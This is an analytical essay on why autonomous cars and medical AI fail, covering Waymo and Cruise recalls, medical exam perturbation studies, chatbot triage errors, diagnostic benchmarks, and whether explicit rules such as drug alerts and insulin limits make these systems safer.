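Krisher (2023) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they stay where they are in similar cases. A car that stays still won't drag a victim even if its software has the victim's position wrong, but it will block lanes more often.

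California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says the state's reasons included an allegation that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. That allegation concerns the company's conduct rather than why the car moved. Koopman (2024) analyses both issues using the reports that Cruise commissioned from Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The published version of Exponent's report is redacted, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and its owner, GM. Exponent's technical findings are still fairly credible because they reflect badly on Cruise, which paid for them.

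### Waymo and school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses, or began to, and then drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car moved.

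The cars already had a rule to stay still for the bus, but a feature that told them to get out of the way overrode it. That feature had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so a test passed before the release was no longer good evidence after it. Waymo's report does not state whether engineers wrote the feature by hand, but the fix resembled reordering a set of written rules, since staying still for the bus now takes priority over getting out of the way.

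Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this defect. It finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025 and believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving when children were being picked up or dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply, but Waymo declined to suspend service.

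On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes these events but does not yet give a probable cause.

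Here the car stopped correctly, then drove on because of a remote worker's answer. Waymo could forbid its cars from passing a bus whatever the remote worker says, but then a car that mistook a parked bus for an active one might wait indefinitely. It could instead require a second person to confirm a "No", which would delay the car but make a single mistake less dangerous.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether Waymo's fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and notes that the total number of incidents is hidden.

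The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while NHTSA's earlier investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, most incidents would have come after the update even though the weekly number had fallen by about 60%. Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes, such as the wrong answer in Austin.

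### Closed lanes, hand signals and flood water

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. This leaves open whether the cars missed the closure or recognised it and gave it too little weight.

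In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down if the car might be in one. But Waymo cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or an injury. In another case, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

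California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company issued two more recalls within days. One covers the closed lanes, and its immediate remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other covers cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and at the end of November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy. A rule to obey police signals is easy to write, and Waymo already uses vision-language models to interpret officers' gestures, so the hard part is probably recognising the signal reliably and keeping the car stopped until the officer releases it.

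In the flood case, the car's perception worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. A hard constraint against entering such water would have helped. Engineers would still have to decide how likely it must be that the water is too deep before the car stops, because stopping on a fast road for every large puddle could cause rear-end crashes. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood, which does not require the cars to assess the water more accurately.

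### Failures without an established cause

IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. A photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* shows a Waymo car standing in the road on 20 December. We cannot tell from the gridlock alone which part was at fault. The cars may have had no suitable rule for dark traffic lights, or a cautious rule that worked for one car but not for hundreds at once. They may also have been waiting for remote workers to answer.

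On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, noting that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The car may have braked as fast as physically possible once the child appeared. Investigators would also have to ask whether it should already have been driving more slowly, as Koopman and colleagues suggest a car should when a ball rolls into the street.

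NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in these zones. The agency opened the petition on 9 October, and it covers an estimated 1,000 driverless-capable cars. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and NHTSA lists no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the cars may have missed the signs or learned from human drivers who speed. A separate check could enforce the posted limit, but it would need data on when each school zone was active.

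The Tesla lorry crashes mostly involve driver assistance, not driverless operation. Koopman, whom Marcus quotes, notes that the lights on the overturned double trailer were in unusual positions, which could have caused a learned detector to err. This is an expert's explanation, not an official finding. In the Fontana crash, it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in which companies reported Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but that does not establish that the software caused them. A driver may have failed to respond, or another road user may have left the driver no time to respond.

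### Would more rules have helped?

| Case | Learned part (probable) | Rule | People | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Kept changing the woman's label | Followed with bad results: ignored her earlier path, delayed and limited braking. Missing: allowance for people away from crossings | Operator looked away; Uber managed risk poorly | NTSB finding |
| Cruise, 2023 | Misjudged the collision | Emergency stop not triggered; car pulled over | State alleged that Cruise withheld information | Reports commissioned by Cruise |
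| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Wrongly predicted that the car was in the way | Present but overridden | Declined to suspend service | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo, Austin bus, 2026 | Needed help with the bus's signals | Stopped, then followed a wrong answer | Remote worker answered wrongly | Preliminary NTSB facts |
| Waymo, freeway closures, 2026 | Missed some closures | Not triggered or ranked too low | Resumed freeway driving after a fix that did not end the problem | Waymo's recall reports |
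| Waymo, flood, 2026 | Detected the water | Missing or too weak: slowed but did not stop | None identified | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo, power cut, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | News reports |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Investigation opened |
| Tesla, school zones, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Allegation |

The flood is the clearest case for a new hard constraint. Uber's car needed a more general rule for tracking objects, and the school-bus defect required a change in priorities. Each added rule can conflict with the existing ones. With n rules, engineers have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is 45 pairs for 10 rules and 4,950 for 100. The school-bus defect came from a conflict between one such pair that appeared only after a change in prediction, so engineers need to retest for conflicts whenever they update a learned model.

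Explicit rules made some failures easier to trace and correct. Waymo identified the feature that made its cars pass school buses and began installing a fix within about six weeks of the first known event. Engineers could have retrained a single network that had learned the same behaviour, but they might not have found such a specific cause.

These cases cannot show how often rules help, because investigators look mainly at failures. If an emergency-braking rule prevented 99 crashes and caused one, only the one would lead to an investigation. The Uber, Cruise and Waymo cars all contained explicit instructions or priorities, so it is unsurprising that some of the causes involved them. An end-to-end car with no such instructions could not fail by following a bad one, but it might fail more often in other ways. Comparing the two designs would require the companies' logs and software, including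 records of when a rule prevented a crash.

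## How reliable is medical AI that rests mainly on learned models?

Nobody has error counts for medical AI like the crash counts for robotaxis. A wrong diagnosis may come to light weeks later or never, whereas a crash leaves a damaged car and a log that investigators can read. The evidence on medical AI's reliability comes from exams, simulated cases and a few studies in clinics, and most of it concerns language models.

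These models do very well on ordinary exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four 2025 models (GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination.

### Exam questions with altered answers

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores come from reasoning or from recognising familiar questions. The researchers replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, with "None of the other answers". The patient, the symptoms and the wrong options stayed the same. A clinician confirmed that the new answer was the right choice for 68 questions.

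All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each fell by 26 to 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign of pattern matching, but the altered questions are also harder for someone who reasons. One original question only required judging that reassurance suited the patient better than the other options, while the altered version required confidence that every other option was wrong. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how much their scores would have dropped. The sample is also small, so DeepSeek-R1's loss of six questions is compatible with a true drop of anywhere from 3 to 19 points. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, so newer models may well lose less. No one seems to have published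 a repeat of the test on the models of 2026.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried other alterations on six models, including GPT-5, in *The Illusion of Readiness*. All the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells medical AI. They used questions that pair a short case with a medical image, and picked 175 that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%.

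| Change to the questions | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle the options, image missing | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffle the options, image present | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Swap in an image that fits a wrong option (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The paper's summary warns that leading systems switch answers after trivial changes, but shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy only when the image was missing. The prompt also told the models to reply only with an option, which makes their guessing without an image less alarming. GPT-4o often refused anyway, which was the safer response, and scored 3.4%.

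Still, GPT-5 probably guessed from which options usually appear together, not from medical judgement. Its accuracy without the image fell to 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions. The test with swapped images matters most for hospitals, which need a model that changes its diagnosis when the scan changes. GPT-5 gave the diagnosis that fitted the new image only about half the time, though Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

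*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (June 2026) tested four somewhat newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max, on cases with added contradictory or emotional details. In 5 of 40 cases with a contradiction, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement while the other three models kept theirs. All four did equally well at recognising which cases were urgent, and the added details rarely changed those judgements. Because the weak points differ between models, a hospital that switches models cannot assume that its earlier tests still apply.

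### Emergencies that a chatbot missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, *Nature Medicine* published a study that Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the chatbot's first independent safety evaluation. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the New York hospital system wrote 60 patient scenarios and presented each to the chatbot under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently decided how urgently each patient needed care.

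ChatGPT Health rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on the cases in between. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and patients whose breathing was about to fail to see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

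Its explanations sometimes mentioned the danger signs even when it advised waiting, according to Medical Economics. The prescribing models in RxEval made a similar error when they had the allergy list but did not apply it.

An overall accuracy score would barely register such failures. Suppose that of 100 users, 5 have an emergency, 30 have nothing urgent and 65 fall in between, and that the chatbot gets 90% of the in-between cases right. With the error rates from the study, its overall accuracy is

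(5 × 0.48) + (30 × 0.35) + (65 × 0.90) ≈ 71 out of 100

If it recognised every emergency, the score would rise only to 74.

The study shows that the early 2026 version of the chatbot could repeatedly miss some life-threatening conditions. The 52% can't be read as the share of real emergencies it misses, because 16 versions of one scenario don't amount to 16 separate patients. If a quarter of the scenarios were emergencies, for example, the figure would rest on 15 situations, and real users also have strokes and allergic reactions. OpenAI has since released newer models, but nobody seems to have published a retest.

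### Hard cases, one question at a time

Language models look much better in studies of diagnosis. In a study published in *Science* in spring 2026, an OpenAI model read the records of emergency patients and gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked from text alone, while doctors in an emergency room also rely on how a patient looks and sounds. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), David Reich, a senior doctor at another hospital system, called the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time", but said it was an open question how to use it to improve care.

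In October 2026, *Science* published a larger test of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), described the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

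A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full record and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test the patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was off track. Another language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems. They also graded a sample of the diagnoses and mostly agreed with the Judge.

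EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases in the 2026 results. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a real hospital would send most of the hard cases to specialists or discuss them in a team. In the 2025 version, physicians spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. None of the patients in the hard cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. The emergency cases are closer to everyday work, so the 33-point gap on them is more relevant to most patients than the gap on the hard cases.

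The models could also have been trained on the journal's cases. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. This check is weaker for newer models, whose training data may include those cases.

MAI-DxO is hard to classify as either learned or hybrid because it uses a fixed procedure to make one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the group's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the procedure, OpenAI's o3 named an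 antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after tests costing $3,431. With the procedure, the same model generated a question for the patient about hand sanitiser and got the diagnosis right for $795.

Running the same models with and without the procedure shows how much it adds. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) gives these figures for the hard cases.

| Model | Alone, with a simple prompt | With the procedure |
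|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 72% | Almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |

The procedure helped the weakest model most and cut GPT-5's estimated testing costs by about $3,000 a case. But it hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 on the emergency cases, so the advantage over physicians on those cases comes almost entirely from the learned models.

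MAI-DxO is neurosymbolic by Marcus's broad definition, because ordinary code controls when the model runs and in what role. But the code contains no rules about diseases, so every medical judgement comes from the network, including the objections to costly tests. Nothing prevents the five simulated doctors from agreeing on a dangerous mistake. The results are good evidence that learned models can diagnose well and that a fixed sequence of steps can help them, but they provide little evidence about hard constraints.

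Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Begeek, patients who agree will talk to the system during their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with those of the doctors.

### When patients do the asking

A model that diagnoses well from a doctor's summary may still be of little use to a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The Oxford-led team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

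When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The models alone correctly identified the kind of care the patient needed in only 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

Users often left out important symptoms, so the models' responses included a relevant condition in only about 70% of the conversations. Users then failed to pick out about half of those correct suggestions, which often came alongside wrong ones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

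The models needed to ask the right questions and give one clear recommendation. Designers could train a model to do that, or write a fixed list of questions for it to ask, as some telephone helplines do for their staff. More medical training would not have helped much, since the models already had the relevant medical knowledge. Nor would adding medical rules have solved the problem, because a rule that sends anyone with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck to hospital does nothing if the user never mentions the stiff neck.

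All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. Researchers would have to repeat the study with people to find out, because Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients (language models playing the user) did not predict how people would fare. MAI-DxO's questions went to a Gatekeeper that always interpreted them correctly and never lost track of a symptom, so its scores probably overstate how well it would do with patients.

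### From better decisions to better health

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to advise clinicians rather than patients. Its early software used decision trees to remind clinicians about some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a joint study by Penda and OpenAI, reports that such rule-based systems worked poorly across the wide variety of situations clinicians face each day. Penda replaced them with AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes at set points in a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician makes the final decision.

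The study compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, but the size of the study and the outside reviewers make it stronger evidence than most. Penda had found that it needed to fit the tool into the visit without overwhelming clinicians with alerts, so the benefit may depend on how a clinic introduces it.

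Patients did not report significantly better health. At follow-up, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two such rates, p₁ and p₂, a study needs about this many patients in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 4.3% and 3.8% would take about 24,000 patients in each group, or about 48,000 in total. The study would have been too small even if every visit had been by a different patient who answered the follow-up, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or with none. Penda and the health organisation PATH planned a randomised trial to measure patient outcomes.

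The evidence is more advanced for mammograms, where the AI is an image classifier rather than a language model. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a fixed rule used the AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each image. According to results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI made screening worse, and it did not. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings. This is good evidence for one narrow task with a radiologist still involved, though the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

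### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

A learned model can also lose accuracy at a hospital whose patients or record-keeping differ from those it was trained on. A well-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, trained it on data from three US health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

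Epic had reported that the model's ability to separate patients with and without sepsis was between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. In Michigan it was 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. The chance that an alarm was correct was therefore

843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis that doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, or about one for every 38 alarms.

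Differences between the patients probably explain only part of the drop. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic. The model's inputs included signs that doctors already suspected an infection, such as orders for antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy could have come from the doctors' own judgment. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had acted.

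Yet the same model may have helped patients elsewhere. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in an emergency department in Cleveland, Ohio, where staff saw the model's alarms for only some patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The hospital had pharmacists and doctors ready to respond to the alarms. An alarm that mostly repeats what doctors suspect can still be useful if it makes them act sooner.

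Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The Michigan figures therefore come from a version that Epic has replaced. Local training should reduce the problem, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model to check. Explicit scores can also perform worse on new patients, as PEN-FAST did when researchers tried it on a different group.

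### Accuracy, worst cases and outcomes

The strongest argument for learned models is their average accuracy. On written cases, the best ones now diagnose better than generalists working alone, and the altered exams are not enough reason to dismiss that result. In the NOHARM test, following even the worst system's advice risked severe harm less often than doing nothing. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a puzzling patient has good reason to consult one of these models.

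The worst-case behaviour of these systems is far less certain. Tests have found serious failures but are too small to show how rare these are. By the rule of three, showing that a chatbot misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000 would take about 3,000 varied emergencies without a miss. The ChatGPT Health study had 60 scenarios, and a developer could now train on most or all of them, so a retest would need new ones.

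Patient outcomes matter most. They can improve even when a model is mediocre, as in Cleveland, or stay much the same when its advice is good, as they may have in Nairobi. But trials report average outcomes, which can hide harm to some patients. If a trial of 20,000 patients ended with ten fewer deaths in the AI group, the AI might have prevented 15 deaths and caused five others. Explicit checks would be worth adding if they could prevent some of those five deaths without losing many of the 15 lives saved.

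## Do explicit rules make medical AI safer?

Some of the earliest medical AI used only rules. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for severe infections. Its several hundred if–then rules drew on the judgement of infection specialists. One rule was, roughly, that if the organism is rod-shaped, stains Gram-negative and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

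MYCIN reasoned backwards. To choose a treatment it needed to know the likely organisms, so it looked for rules that concluded something about organisms, and then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules. When no rule could supply a fact, it asked the doctor. It multiplied each rule's strength by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the doctor was only 0.8 sure that the organism grew without oxygen, the rule above gave 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A second rule that supported the same organism with strength 0.7 raised the total to

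0.48 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.84

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients each supplied a prescription for every case. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for a medical student. MYCIN always covered the treatable organisms, while two of the five Stanford specialists each failed to do so once.

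The result shows that rules could match specialists in a narrow field, but not that rules were better. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, and each set of 80 ratings covered the same ten patients. A person had also helped MYCIN with perception by turning each patient's record into a clear written summary.

MYCIN never entered routine use, and several of the obstacles had little to do with the quality of its rules. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows a doctor typing answers to the program's questions at a terminal, and a session could easily take half an hour. Hospitals had no electronic records from which the program could read the answers. Yu and colleagues also left open whether doctors would accept MYCIN, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible for its advice.

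### Drug alerts and the people who ignore them

Hospitals adopted rules in a simpler form, as checks on the orders doctors typed into a computer. Bates and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention on Prevention of Serious Medication Errors*, studied a Boston hospital before and after it introduced computerised ordering. Serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. Injuries from preventable errors fell by only 17%, which could have been due to chance. The system also offered menus of standard doses and eliminated illegible handwriting, so its alerts account for only part of the reduction in errors.

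Clinicians override most drug safety alerts. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found override rates between 49% and 96%. An override can be correct, for example when the doctor knows that a patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years. But in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) judged only about half of outpatient clinicians' overrides appropriate.

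Arithmetic explains much of this behaviour. Suppose doctors place 10,000 orders, 50 of them harmful, and a rule catches 95% of the harmful orders but wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Harmful orders | Other orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Alerts | 47.5 | 995 | 1,042.5 |

About 4.6% of alerts (47.5 of 1,042.5) are correct. A doctor who sees five alerts a day gets a correct one about every four working days, and soon learns that clicking "override" is nearly always right. If doctors come to dismiss 90% of alerts without reading them, the rule stops about five of the 50 harmful orders, even though it would still detect 95% of them in a laboratory test.

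The false alerts would be worth the time they take if doctors kept reading them. At 30 seconds each, the 1,042 alerts take under nine hours in total, or 11 minutes for each harmful order caught. But they also use up doctors' attention, which is limited.

Turning the alert into a hard constraint prevents overrides but can cause a worse problem by delaying drugs that patients need. Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, randomly assigned clinicians to an alert that nearly always blocked orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians gave up the combination after 57% of the blocking alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, and the researchers stopped the trial early.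 The combination was usually wrong, but some patients needed both drugs, so hard stops are better suited to combinations that are almost never right.

### A learned filter for the alerts

A learned model could use details that the rule doesn't include, such as kidney function or how long the patient has taken both drugs, to hide alerts that are probably false. Suppose it hides 80% of the false alerts in the example and 5% of the correct ones. That leaves 199 false alerts and 45 correct ones, so the chance that an alert is right rises from 4.6% to 18%. The filter also hides the alerts for about two harmful orders. It still prevents more harm overall if doctors act on a large enough share of the remaining correct alerts, and the break-even point is a relative increase of just over 5% in that share.

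Training the filter on the wrong data could undo this benefit. Past overrides are the easiest data to collect, but if busy doctors wrongly dismissed many alerts, a filter trained on those overrides learns to hide real dangers. Pharmacists who review a sample of alerts would provide better labels. A hospital can also exempt the most dangerous drug combinations from the filter.

Correct alerts that a filter hides are hard to find afterwards. In the example, the filter hides about 800 alerts, of which 0.3% are correct. A pharmacist who checks 100 hidden alerts has a 74% chance of finding no correct ones, and would need to check about 1,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

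A learned model can also raise its own alerts when an order looks unusual for the patient. Segal and colleagues (2019) tested such a system, made by MedAware, in an Israeli hospital (*Reducing Drug Prescription Errors and Adverse Drug Events*). It raised alerts on only 0.4% of orders. Reviewers judged 85% of the alerts valid, and 43% of them led doctors to change what they ordered. These results are far better than those of ordinary alerts, but they don't measure how many harmful orders went through without an alert. They therefore support using such a model alongside fixed allergy checks rather than in place of them.

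### Insulin pumps

Automated insulin delivery is probably the best-tested use of explicit control in medicine. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller predicts future levels, and a pump adjusts the insulin. Many controllers use readable equations rather than neural networks. Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 168 people to either such a system or a sensor and a pump they adjusted themselves. The automated group's time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% of the day, while the other group stayed at 59%. The automated group also spent slightly less time with dangerously low glucose.

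This shows that an explicit controller can improve patients' glucose, but not whether a learned one would do better. Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) at the University of Virginia compared the two in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*. Their original controller solves an optimisation problem each time it chooses a dose. They trained a neural network to reproduce its outputs and kept explicit safety limits on the insulin the system could deliver. Fifteen adults used each version for 20 hours in a hotel, in random order.

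| | Original controller | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range | 87% | 86% |
| Time below range | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Computation needed | About six times as much | — |

Given identical inputs, the two versions' recommendations differed by an average of only 0.031 units of insulin an hour. But a small average difference doesn't rule out a rare, large error, and 300 hours of use would probably not reveal one. The limits guard against such errors. If the network recommended ten times the right dose, a cap would reduce it, whatever input caused the error.

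The trial had no group that used the network without limits, so it can't show how much harm the limits prevent. It does show that engineers can replace the calculation inside a system with such limits with a learned model and lose almost no performance, at least over one day.

Insulin suits this design unusually well. The system controls one number, measures it every few minutes and can reduce the dose at any time. But a cap on insulin only protects against overdose. A patient whose pump delivers too little for several hours can develop ketoacidosis, as one person in the automated group of the 2019 trial did. Most medical decisions have neither a single number to control nor a safe option of doing nothing.

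### Language models with a library

Developers who want a language model to follow medical knowledge usually add that knowledge to its prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches guidelines or drug information and adds the most relevant passages. Some systems instead search a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labeled links, such as a "belongs to" link from "amoxicillin" to "penicillins".

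*Improving Large Language Model Applications in Biomedicine with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, McCoy and Wright, 2025) pooled 20 studies that compared models with and without retrieval. Retrieval multiplied the odds of good performance by 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). With that improvement, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly without retrieval would answer about 76% correctly with it.

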